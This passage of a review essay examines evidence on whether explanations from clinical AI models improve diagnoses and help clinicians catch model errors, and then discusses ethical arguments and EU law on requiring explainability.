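Here d is the average change divided by its standard deviation across clinicians. In the 2025 melanoma study d was 0.29, so 93 clinicians would be needed. With 25 clinicians, the chance of detecting the same effect is about 30%. The 25 dermatologists in that study who took part on site, using an eye-tracking device, gained 2.3 points, which was not significant. Gambetti and colleagues found that studies of explanations typically have fewer than 25 clinicians, so a report of "no significant effect" from a typical study is weak evidence against a modest effect.

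### Skin disease in primary care

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each of 153 primary care physicians to one of four displays, which avoided the problem of showing explanations in a fixed order. One display showed the model's prediction and its confidence. The other three added a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026.

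Each physician looked at photographs of 12 cases of skin disease, ten of them drawn from the same four conditions, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points across the four displays combined. The gain was largest with the prediction alone, at 25.8 points, and smallest with the written explanation, at 17.7.

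The gap between those two gains is 8.1 points in favour of the prediction alone, with a 95% interval from 20.7 points in the same direction to 4.4 points in favour of the written explanation. This result does not establish that written explanations hurt these physicians, but it makes a large benefit unlikely. With about 38 physicians per display, the study could detect the large effect of the advice but not a modest difference between displays.

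Explanations had plenty of room to improve the physicians' diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the model would be right about 79% of the time, but only about a third of the physicians' first choices were correct with its help. Many physicians evidently did not put the model's diagnosis first, and none of the three explanations made them significantly more likely to put it first than the prediction alone did.

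An image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a separate system, then wrote plausible reasons to support them. The written explanations therefore could not have been faithful accounts of how the classifier reached its predictions.

Xu and colleagues did find that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). But this is again a comparison with no AI, so part of the improvement may come from seeing a prediction at all.

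The researchers also tested 623 members of the public on the simpler task of distinguishing melanomas from moles. This time written explanations produced the largest gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, although the displays again did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. The two groups did different tasks, so this reversal is weak evidence about the effect of medical training.

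### Marks on head scans

The reader study with the strongest design is a trial on bleeding inside the skull, described in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). Its 125 participants, from ten countries, each reviewed the same 50 head CT scans in three sessions: one without AI, one with the model's prediction, and one with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The order of the sessions was random, so practice should not favour any condition.

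The researchers found that underreliance, or rejecting correct advice, harmed participants' performance more than following wrong advice did. Annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding, but it did not make reading faster.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, which was published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The main figure is an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28), which would take a reader who is right 80% of the time to 88%. But the figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the effect of the prediction as well as that of the annotations. It also applies only to cases in which the advice was correct, and the model was wrong in 20% of the trial's cases. The odds ratio therefore overstates what annotations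 would add in practice to a system that already gives predictions.

Annotations may be more useful than other explanations because they also provide medical information. A mark over a small bleed shows a doctor where to look, and the doctor can then see the blood directly. This could improve the diagnosis even if the mark did not reflect what the model had used. A list of inputs that raised a patient's risk mostly repeats values already in the record.

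### Chest X-rays

Results on chest X-rays also favour annotating the image. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports an earlier experiment by Gaube's group, in which internal and emergency medicine physicians benefited from annotated advice, while radiologists gained only slightly. However, all the advice was correct, so following it could only help.

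In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two types of explanation in a randomised study of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Some saw local explanations, which marked the relevant part of the X-ray, and others saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with typical images from other patients. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones.

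This is one of the larger differences between types of explanation in the literature, but the study had no group that received the advice alone, so it does not show whether either type is better than no explanation. Accuracy with the advice alone might have been 80%, in which case both types helped, or 93%, in which case the global explanations did harm.

### Drug doses

Prescriptions are harder to score than diagnoses because there is often no single correct dose. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how much AI advice changed what doctors prescribed. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 patient cases each on a computer and asked for doses of two drugs.

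Each doctor saw some cases with no advice, some with the doses that other doctors had prescribed, some with an AI recommendation, and some with the recommendation and a simple explanation showing the most important inputs. The AI recommendation significantly changed the doctors' doses, but adding the explanation did not increase the recommendation's influence.

Greater influence would not necessarily have improved decisions, since doctors can also move towards a worse dose. But the study shows that an explanation can leave decisions unchanged even when doctors take notice of the advice. It also supports the doubts about clinicians' ratings, because doctors who called the explanation useful were no more likely to have changed their doses in response to it.

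### When more explanation makes things worse

The clearest case of a negative effect is a breast cancer study of 28 clinicians in the review by Ud Din and colleagues. More detailed explanations lowered the clinicians' diagnostic performance, possibly because the extra detail competed with the patient's images for their attention. This fits Gambetti and colleagues' finding that explanations frequently increase the mental effort clinicians need to make a decision. Because the study is small, it is better evidence that detailed explanations can do harm than of how much harm they do.

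An average can also hide the fact that some clinicians do worse with explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing a prototype model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding prototypes as explanations made no further significant difference on average, but some sonographers did worse with them than with the prediction alone. The explanations also had no significant effect on trust or reliance.

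If such differences between people are stable, a hospital could let each clinician decide whether to display explanations. Ten sonographers are too few to show that they are stable, because some would do worse the second time by chance even if the explanations had no effect on anyone.

### Task, type and expertise

The studies that included advice alone can be sorted by what clinicians had to do and what they saw.

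| Task | Explanation | Result compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grading brain tumours | Heat map | No significant difference |
| Diagnosing melanoma | Named features with outlines | No significant difference in 2024, gain of 2.8 points in 2025 |
| Diagnosing skin disease | Heat map, similar images or written reasons | No significant difference |
| Finding bleeding on head CT | Annotations | Reported benefit, mainly on difficult scans |
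| Choosing drug doses | Important inputs | No greater influence on doses |
| Estimating fetal age | Prototypes | No significant difference |

Named features and annotations have the best results, and both point to something a clinician can check in the image, but this pattern rests on two studies, one of which used a fixed order. Each type of explanation was also tested on a different task, with a different model and group of clinicians, so heat maps might have done as well as annotations on head scans, and annotations might not have helped the neurosurgeons. Only an experiment that tests several types on the same cases can rank them, and the one Xu and colleagues ran was too small to do this.

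The evidence conflicts on whether more experienced clinicians benefit more from explanations. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) gained slightly more from explanations, with a correlation of 0.2. Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the AI's diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when the explanation was added. In the 2025 study, years of experience made no difference. On chest X-rays, the non-specialists gained more than the specialists.

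The type of explanation may account for part of this. A term such as "pseudopods" helps only doctors who know what these finger-like projections look like, while a mark on an X-ray helps most when the doctor would not have known where to look. If so, explanations that use specialist terms should help experts more, and those that show locations should help non-experts more, but none of these studies tested this directly. A correlation of 0.2 is also too weak to justify giving explanations only to specialists.

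There is much stronger evidence that advice improves decisions more than explanations do. Advice alone added 5.2 points for neurosurgeons, 6.1 in the 2024 melanoma study and 25.8 for primary care physicians, and it reduced the sonographers' error by a third. No explanation in these studies has a well-supported effect of similar size. To improve the average decision, a hospital choosing between a more accurate model and a better explanation of its current one will therefore usually have more reason to choose the more accurate model.

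### From reader studies to patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from clinicians working through prepared cases on a screen. They had no patient to examine and often no medical history, and their mistakes had no consequences. The mix of cases was also unusual. Half of the images in the 2025 melanoma study showed melanomas, whereas most moles a dermatologist sees are harmless.

In a live deployment in an emergency department, 45 physicians saw a model's predictions with heat maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. Because the predictions and heat maps appeared together, the study cannot show whether the physicians would have been more willing to use the predictions with a different explanation or none. The result suggests that gains in reader studies may not carry over to a busy department, where physicians have often formed a view of the patient before they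 look at the model's output.

None of these studies measured whether patients lived longer, recovered faster or avoided unnecessary treatment. A trial could measure this by giving some hospitals a model with explanations and others the same model without them, but it might have to be very large. For example, if explanations improved diagnostic accuracy by one percentage point, and one in ten of the corrected diagnoses prevented a death, a death rate of 5% would fall to 4.9%. A trial would need about 740,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if it assigned whole hospitals instead of individual patients.

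Researchers could run a smaller trial by measuring outcomes that are more common than death and closer to the decision, such as unnecessary biopsies, missed bleeds that a later scan reveals, or the time until a deteriorating patient receives treatment.

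## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes?

Few studies have tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when a model is wrong, and most of those found no such benefit. In theory, a doctor who sees bad reasons will reject the advice that comes with them, so explanations should reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Catching those few errors could make a model safer even if the average decision did not improve. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 11 considered safety, and only six measured it directly, for example by including cases that the model had misclassified.

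The goal is for clinicians to follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. Rejecting more wrong advice is not enough, because a doctor who ignores the model altogether never follows its mistakes but also gets no benefit from its correct predictions. Researchers therefore have to report separately how clinicians respond to right advice and to wrong advice.

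### From explanation to correction

Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays has learned to report pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Five things have to happen for an explanation to prevent a wrong diagnosis.

| What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The explanation shows what the model used | The heat map highlights the lungs, although the model relies on signs of age |
| The fault is visible in the explanation | The model relies on a property of the whole image, such as blur, which a heat map cannot locate |
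| The clinician looks at the explanation | The clinician reads only the diagnosis |
| The clinician recognises the fault | The clinician sees highlighted ribs but does not connect them with age |
| The clinician overrules the model | The clinician has doubts but accepts the diagnosis anyway |

If each of these five things happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, the explanation would lead to a correction in about 33% (0.8⁵) of the cases in which the model was wrong. In the remaining cases it could do harm, because a convincing reason makes wrong advice more persuasive.

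Heat maps often fail to reveal a model's faults. In earlier studies, some maps did not change when altered X-rays changed the model's predictions, and some did not reveal a blur to users who were not looking for one. Clinicians may also overlook a visible fault. Ud Din and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Explanations can even change a clinician's mind for the worse. Among the neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours, 31% of the changes prompted by heat maps were incorrect.

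### A trial with deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

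The clinicians first assessed two patients each without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They then each assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| Model | Change from baseline with prediction alone, in points (95% interval) | Change from baseline with prediction and heat map |
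|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased predictions was much larger than the benefit from the standard ones. Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. However, the interval rules out only a full recovery and is compatible with a partial one of up to 7.2 points, nearly two thirds of the loss.

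The results for the standard model are another reason to doubt that the heat maps exposed the bias. The maps were associated with a 1.5-point gain in accuracy with that model, not much less than the 2.3-point gain with the biased model. If clinicians had used the maps to detect bad reasoning, the gain should have been far larger with the biased model.

This failure was not simply due to unfaithful maps. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, so the fault was visible, but a clinician had to work out that highlighted bone meant the model was responding to age. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the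 explanation and what it means.

Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to recognise a pattern. A hospital could find this bias more easily, without heat maps, by comparing the model's pneumonia predictions for several hundred patients above and below 80.

Two smaller experiments that Ud Din and colleagues describe also found no benefit. In the first, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced their over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how radiologists respond to such displays, not how well a particular algorithm works. In the second, 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate with colour-coded saliency maps than with the AI's predictions alone.

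### Agreeing with a model that is often wrong

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to each review a model's predictions of whether ten patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. The model was right about the first five patients and wrong about the last five, and the clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong. For every patient, they saw SHAP values, a decision tree fitted to similar patients, and a Bayesian network, which is a readable model of how the variables depend on one another. On average, they agreed with 86% of the predictions.

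Ud Din and colleagues present the 86% as agreement with misclassified cases, but it covers all ten patients. Clinicians agreed with an average of 8.6 of the ten predictions, only five of which were correct, so they must still have accepted an average of at least 3.6 of the five wrong ones, or 72%.

The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations caused this agreement. The clinicians may have come to trust the model after five correct predictions in a row, before it made any mistakes. The mistakes may also have been hard to recognise. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic, and some of those decisions could reasonably have gone the other way. Two clinicians who thought aloud during the test seemed to find the misclassified patients harder to judge. One of them spent longer on those patients' records,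 yet both agreed with 90% of the predictions.

The clinicians with more years of practice tended to agree more often. The two who were sceptical about AI agreed 90% of the time, compared with 70% to 80% for the three who were familiar with it. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), six radiologists judged whether 36 lung nodules on CT images were malignant. For 12 nodules they saw only the model's rating, with no explanation. For another 12 they also saw scores for properties such as roundness and margin sharpness, and for the last 12 they saw the scores and a prototype image for each property. The model was wrong about half of the nodules in each set.

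When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate with both scores and prototypes. When it was wrong, they were least accurate with both, and scores alone made little difference. They were about equally confident in the model's correct ratings in all three conditions, but their confidence in its wrong ratings tended to rise as the explanation became fuller. Ud Din and colleagues summarise these results differently, saying that the explanations raised confidence in correct predictions too, which would be less worrying.

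The result is tentative because there were only six radiologists and each display came with different nodules. The radiologists also saw only one slice of each scan, whereas they normally examine nodules in three dimensions, and the resulting uncertainty may have made them easier to persuade. Even so, most thought the property scores had helped them judge malignancy.

An explanation like this can let more mistakes through and still raise average accuracy. Suppose it adds two percentage points to clinicians' accuracy when the model is right and costs them ten when the model is wrong. The model in this study has a reported accuracy of 93%, so the average change in normal use would be:

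0.93 × 2 − 0.07 × 10 = +1.2 points

In a test where half the outputs are wrong, the same explanation would lower accuracy by four points. A trial that reports only average accuracy in normal use could therefore miss a loss of safety.

In Xu and colleagues' study of skin disease, explanations made wrong advice more persuasive to people without medical training. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong advice lowered lay participants' accuracy by 14.6 points when they saw only the prediction, and by 21.1 points when they also saw a language model's reasons for it. Physicians were better at resisting explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Knowing the subject probably helps people recognise a bad reason, although radiologists in the experiment with 101 participants rejected a language model's wrong diagnoses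 just as often without its step-by-step reasons.

### Insulin doses and shuffled explanations

In He, Ying and colleagues' (2026) *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Four of the clinicians had one to three years of experience, and the other four had somewhat more. They chose each dose first without AI, then with a neural network's recommended dose, and finally with that recommendation and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

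| | No AI | Recommended dose | Recommended dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians were significantly more accurate with the explained recommendation than without AI, and the benefit was concentrated among the less experienced ones. The reduction of 0.12 units from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians always saw the explained version last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

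The way the researchers improved their explanations could make a faulty model harder to detect. The method fits a formula to the neural network's doses, much as Kernel SHAP does, but with an additional penalty. In simplified form, it minimises:

error in matching the network's doses + λ × conflict with medical rules

In one case, a patient's insulin dose before lunch fell from 6 to 3 units, and the blood glucose after lunch then rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the next recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. With the penalty, the explanation showed the combination raising the dose. But the penalty changed only the explanation, not the neural network or its recommendation. If the original explanation was faithful to the network, the network did respond the wrong way, and clinicians could no longer see this in the new explanation.

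Specialists judged 74.3% of the items in the final explanations entirely correct, compared with 52.5% in the original ones, so the explanations became more plausible. But a doctor can use an explanation to catch a mistake only if the explanation can look wrong when the model is wrong.

He and colleagues also tested nonsensical explanations. For ten cases, they kept the network's real dose recommendation but secretly shuffled the inputs and their contributions, so that the displayed reasons contradicted medical knowledge. They then calculated a benefit score from the clinicians' confidence and the accuracy of their doses. The benefit was smaller than with the proper explanations and in some cases turned into harm, especially for the less experienced clinicians.

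This shows that the clinicians did not ignore the explanations, but not whether they could detect a faulty model. A clinician who noticed that the reasons made no sense and therefore distrusted the dose would have reacted as the safety argument recommends, but would have scored worse because the dose was no worse than usual. A clinician who believed the nonsensical reasons and changed the dose accordingly would also have scored badly. To tell these reactions apart, researchers would have to pair wrong doses with faithful explanations of how the network reached them, and count how often clinicians overruled the dose.

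### Showing both sides or withholding advice

Some researchers have changed how a system presents its advice instead of improving the explanation. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested a system that shows two heat maps supporting opposing diagnoses. It recommends neither, so the clinician has to decide between them, like a judge hearing two lawyers.

Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists looked for fractures on 18 difficult spinal X-rays, first on their own and then with the two maps. Accuracy rose by 0.24 overall, and the researchers reported a significant improvement among experienced participants on complex cases (P = 0.045). Less experienced participants benefited less, possibly because comparing two arguments is demanding.

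Participants may have improved partly because they looked at the same X-ray twice. They also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the opposing maps, which may itself reduce automation bias, so the effect of the maps is hard to isolate. An improvement over unaided diagnosis also does not show that clinicians are better at resisting wrong advice. Testing that would require showing some participants a conventional recommendation for the same X-rays, including some for which the recommendation was wrong.

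Another design slows clinicians down in reaching an answer. In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), the system gives clinicians example cases for each possible diagnosis instead of advice, so they have to make the comparison themselves. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy among 16 clinicians rose significantly, from 78.8% to 80.9%, and that specialists benefited most.

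These two designs account for both positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review. They are promising, but they prevent over-reliance by withholding advice, which also deprives clinicians of correct recommendations. In the trial on bleeding inside the skull, rejecting correct advice did more damage than following wrong advice. Whether withholding advice is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the model is right and how serious its mistakes are.

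### Showing how the model did on similar cases

A system can also keep its recommendation and add a warning when it is likely to be wrong. In the medical journal article *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend showing physicians how well a model performed on earlier cases like the current one. Their evidence is a study of 272 participants, who were evidently not physicians. The number matches an experiment in *Beyond Predictions* by Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), all four of whom also worked on the 2026 article. In that experiment, American adults recruited online guessed whether strangers earned more than $80,000 a year.

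Participants saw details such as age, education and working hours for 40 people, and most also saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time. One group saw nothing else. Others also saw the model's overall accuracy, its confidence in the current prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. To calculate this last figure, the researchers trained a decision tree to group people by whether the model tended to be right about them.

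Participants without AI were right 78.0% of the time, and those who saw only the predictions were right 79.0% of the time. Adding the overall accuracy gave 79.6%, adding the accuracy for similar people gave 81.5%, and adding confidence gave 82.5%. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI.

How people treated the eight wrong predictions matters more for safety. The researchers chose four for which the model's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were low, which should warn the user, and four for which both were misleadingly high. The table compares people's odds of following the model with the odds for those who saw only its predictions.

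| Added information | Model right | Model wrong, low figure | Model wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Confidence | 2.1 times | 0.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 times | 0.6 times | 1.9 times |

Both kinds of case-by-case figure made people more likely to reject a wrong prediction when the figure was low, but more likely to accept it when the figure was high. Across all eight wrong predictions, neither kind significantly changed how often people followed the model, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from people following correct predictions more often.

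Gurney and colleagues say that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Their table supports this only when that information is compared with a display of the model's confidence, and the difference was not statistically significant. People were more likely to follow a confident mistake when they saw information about similar cases than when they saw the prediction alone.

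The value of such a warning depends on the accuracy of the method that produces it. The decision tree was 66% accurate at telling the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. If it were equally accurate on both, and 200 of 1,000 predictions were wrong, it would flag 132 of the wrong predictions and 272 of the correct ones, so two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

The participants also learned after every guess whether they had been right, which may have taught them how far to trust the figures. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out. A hospital may also have few cases similar to an unusual patient's. If the model was right for eight of ten similar earlier patients, the screen would show 80%, but the 95% interval would run from 44% to 97%.

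## Should a clinical model have to be explainable?

Explanations have so far done little to help clinicians catch a model's mistakes, which weakens one argument for requiring them. Other arguments do not depend on accuracy. For example, if a hospital refuses a patient a treatment, the patient may deserve to know why, even if the reason does not improve anyone's diagnosis. The dispute is therefore also about what developers and hospitals owe patients.

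### The case for a requirement

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) examined decision-support systems from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives. It then applied four principles of medical ethics: respecting patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. It concluded that leaving out explainability threatens these values.

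Amann and colleagues base one of their legal arguments on informed consent. Patients have to understand a procedure before they agree to it. A doctor can outline how an MRI scan works and what its risks are, but they argue that a doctor cannot do this for an opaque model. However, the minimum they ask for is an account of what the system takes in and produces, and of how it learned from examples. A doctor can describe both for a black box, and can add how often it is wrong if somebody has measured that. The consent argument therefore supports plain documentation more than explanations of each prediction.

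Another argument concerns liability. If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the doctor was right to follow or overrule the model. Amann and colleagues cite legal scholars who expect contract and malpractice law to make explainability necessary in practice, because doctors may have to use a tool to avoid a lawsuit. A doctor who knows the model's reasons can defend the decision to follow or overrule it. However, an unfaithful explanation would give the court false reasons for the model's output. A record of the inputs, the output, the model's version and its test results would provide much of what the court needs.

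Documentation is less helpful to someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose a patient's record wrongly lists chemotherapy, and this raises the predicted risk of readmission. A faithful explanation would show that chemotherapy raised the risk, and the patient could point out the mistake. The model's accuracy across thousands of other patients would not reveal this error.

Even so, an independent review can change a decision without explaining the model. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not. The vendors also earn part of their fee from the savings on denials, which a patient might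 well want to know and no feature attribution would show.

Amann and colleagues also expect explanations to expose errors. This is more plausible for developers checking whether a model has learned shortcuts than for clinicians judging a single prediction.

They make an exception when an explanation is impossible, and accept good performance as sufficient. How many models this exempts depends on what counts as an explanation. LIME or SHAP will produce an output for almost any model that uses patient records, so hardly any of these models are exempt if that output is enough. If an explanation must also pass tests of faithfulness, many deep networks might be exempt.

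### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, rejects a general requirement that clinical models be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism isn't settled. They rely on evidence that the treatments work. London argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so insisting on a model people can understand may reduce accuracy for little benefit. He recommends that regulators instead restrict each model to tasks on which studies have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

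Trusting a treatment because its mechanism is plausible can be dangerous. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress the extra beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (1991), which tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

Amann and colleagues compare models with laboratory tests instead of drugs. Doctors cannot explain an individual test result, but they know in general which chemical reactions produce such results. By analogy, a general account of a model, such as a ranking of its inputs, may be enough for some uses, while riskier uses also need explanations of individual predictions.

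Test results also carry over to new hospitals better for drugs than for models. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas the chest X-ray network described earlier missed almost every case of fluid in the lungs at a second institution. London can accept this point because it is a reason to test models locally and repeatedly, not to explain them.

The asthma rule is a more serious problem for London's view. The rule would have scored well in a test on past records. The harm would have appeared only in a trial where the model helped decide who went home, and patients in that trial would have suffered it. Even then, the trial's main result could have hidden the harm, as this invented trial shows.

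| Patients | Share of the trial | Deaths under usual care | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 90% | 11% | 10% |
| With asthma | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 10.4% | 10.0% |

Overall, fewer patients die with the model, although deaths among those with asthma double. Researchers would discover this if they analysed the asthmatic patients separately, but they would need a reason to do so, and reading the model provides one. This reply does not refute London's main point, since the trial still settles whether the model is safe. It supports giving explanations to the people who design the tests, but has little bearing on whether a doctor on the ward needs them.

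### Reasons for a single decision

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a narrower objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that current post-model methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A doctor shown a heat map still has to guess what the network found, and the map itself can be wrong, so the doctor has two uncertain outputs to judge. They recommend thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals, as a better safeguard. They still see a use for explanations in checking a model's overall behaviour.

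Supporters of requiring explanations can reply that validation does not justify a single decision either, since a model that is right for 90% of patients may be wrong for this one. That is true, but explanations help only if they distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. On chest X-rays, the network's confidence did this better than its heat maps. Validation also measures the model's error rate, whereas few hospitals know how often the explanations they display are unfaithful.

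A better reply is that the objection does not apply to models that are readable by design. A doctor can check every step of a six-item points score, which is why Rudin wants readable models for high-stakes decisions. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument is then a reason to choose such a model where it is accurate enough and otherwise to rely on validation, as with most image models.

The word "current" in their title also matters, because they wrote before language models could give written reasons. The trial of such reasons with 101 radiologists does not overturn their conclusion, because it did not test whether the reasons were faithful.

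### Who needs the explanation

Later ethical work has mostly focused on how much explanation a particular use requires. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, propose minimum standards for the main groups involved instead of a complete account of the model. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, ask whether and how far explainability is worth pursuing.

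Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, examined one case, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. They concluded that the value of explainability depends on whether it is technically feasible, how well the system has been validated, who uses it, and what part it plays in the decision. Their conclusion is much more conditional than that of the 2020 paper, which shares two of the same authors. A list of contributions is more useful to the team that reviews missed cases the following week than to a dispatcher, who has only seconds to act and cannot study it.

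The arguments conflict less once they are matched to the people they concern.

| Purpose | Arguments that bear on it | What would serve it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer finds faults | Error detection; Ghassemi and colleagues do not object to this use | Data summaries, a readable model, or several post-model methods followed by experiments |
| A regulator or hospital committee audits the model | Accountability; London's demand for tested performance | Documentation, test results for each group of patients, and a global explanation |
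| A clinician decides about a patient | Error detection; Ghassemi and colleagues' objection | Known accuracy for similar patients, and a readable model where one performs well |
| A patient understands or contests a decision | Informed consent and contestability | A plain account of the model's role and, for a challenge, a faithful local explanation |

London's comparison with drugs is strongest for the clinician, who needs to know that following the model leads to good results. It is weakest for the patient whose record has an incorrect chemotherapy entry, because no trial will correct an individual record. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection also applies to this patient, since an unfaithful explanation would lead the patient to check the wrong entry.

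Requiring explanations can also shift more of the blame for errors to doctors without improving care. If a hospital displays reasons with every prediction, a court may hold that the doctor should have noticed the errors, even though the evidence so far suggests that these displays do little to help anyone notice them.

### European law

The EU's AI Act classes most diagnostic models as high-risk because they are medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps users explain or interpret its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias,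 interpret the output correctly and override it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the amendment described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they will apply from 2 December 2027.

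Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, the sorting of emergency calls, and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for healthcare services. An ordinary cancer classifier is high-risk as a medical device, not under Annex III, so a patient it misdiagnoses has no right to an explanation under this article. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it relies on the same high-risk classification, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

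Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person, with tighter limits when they use health data. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Amann and colleagues wrote in 2020, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

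The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check, and the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is a counterfactual explanation.

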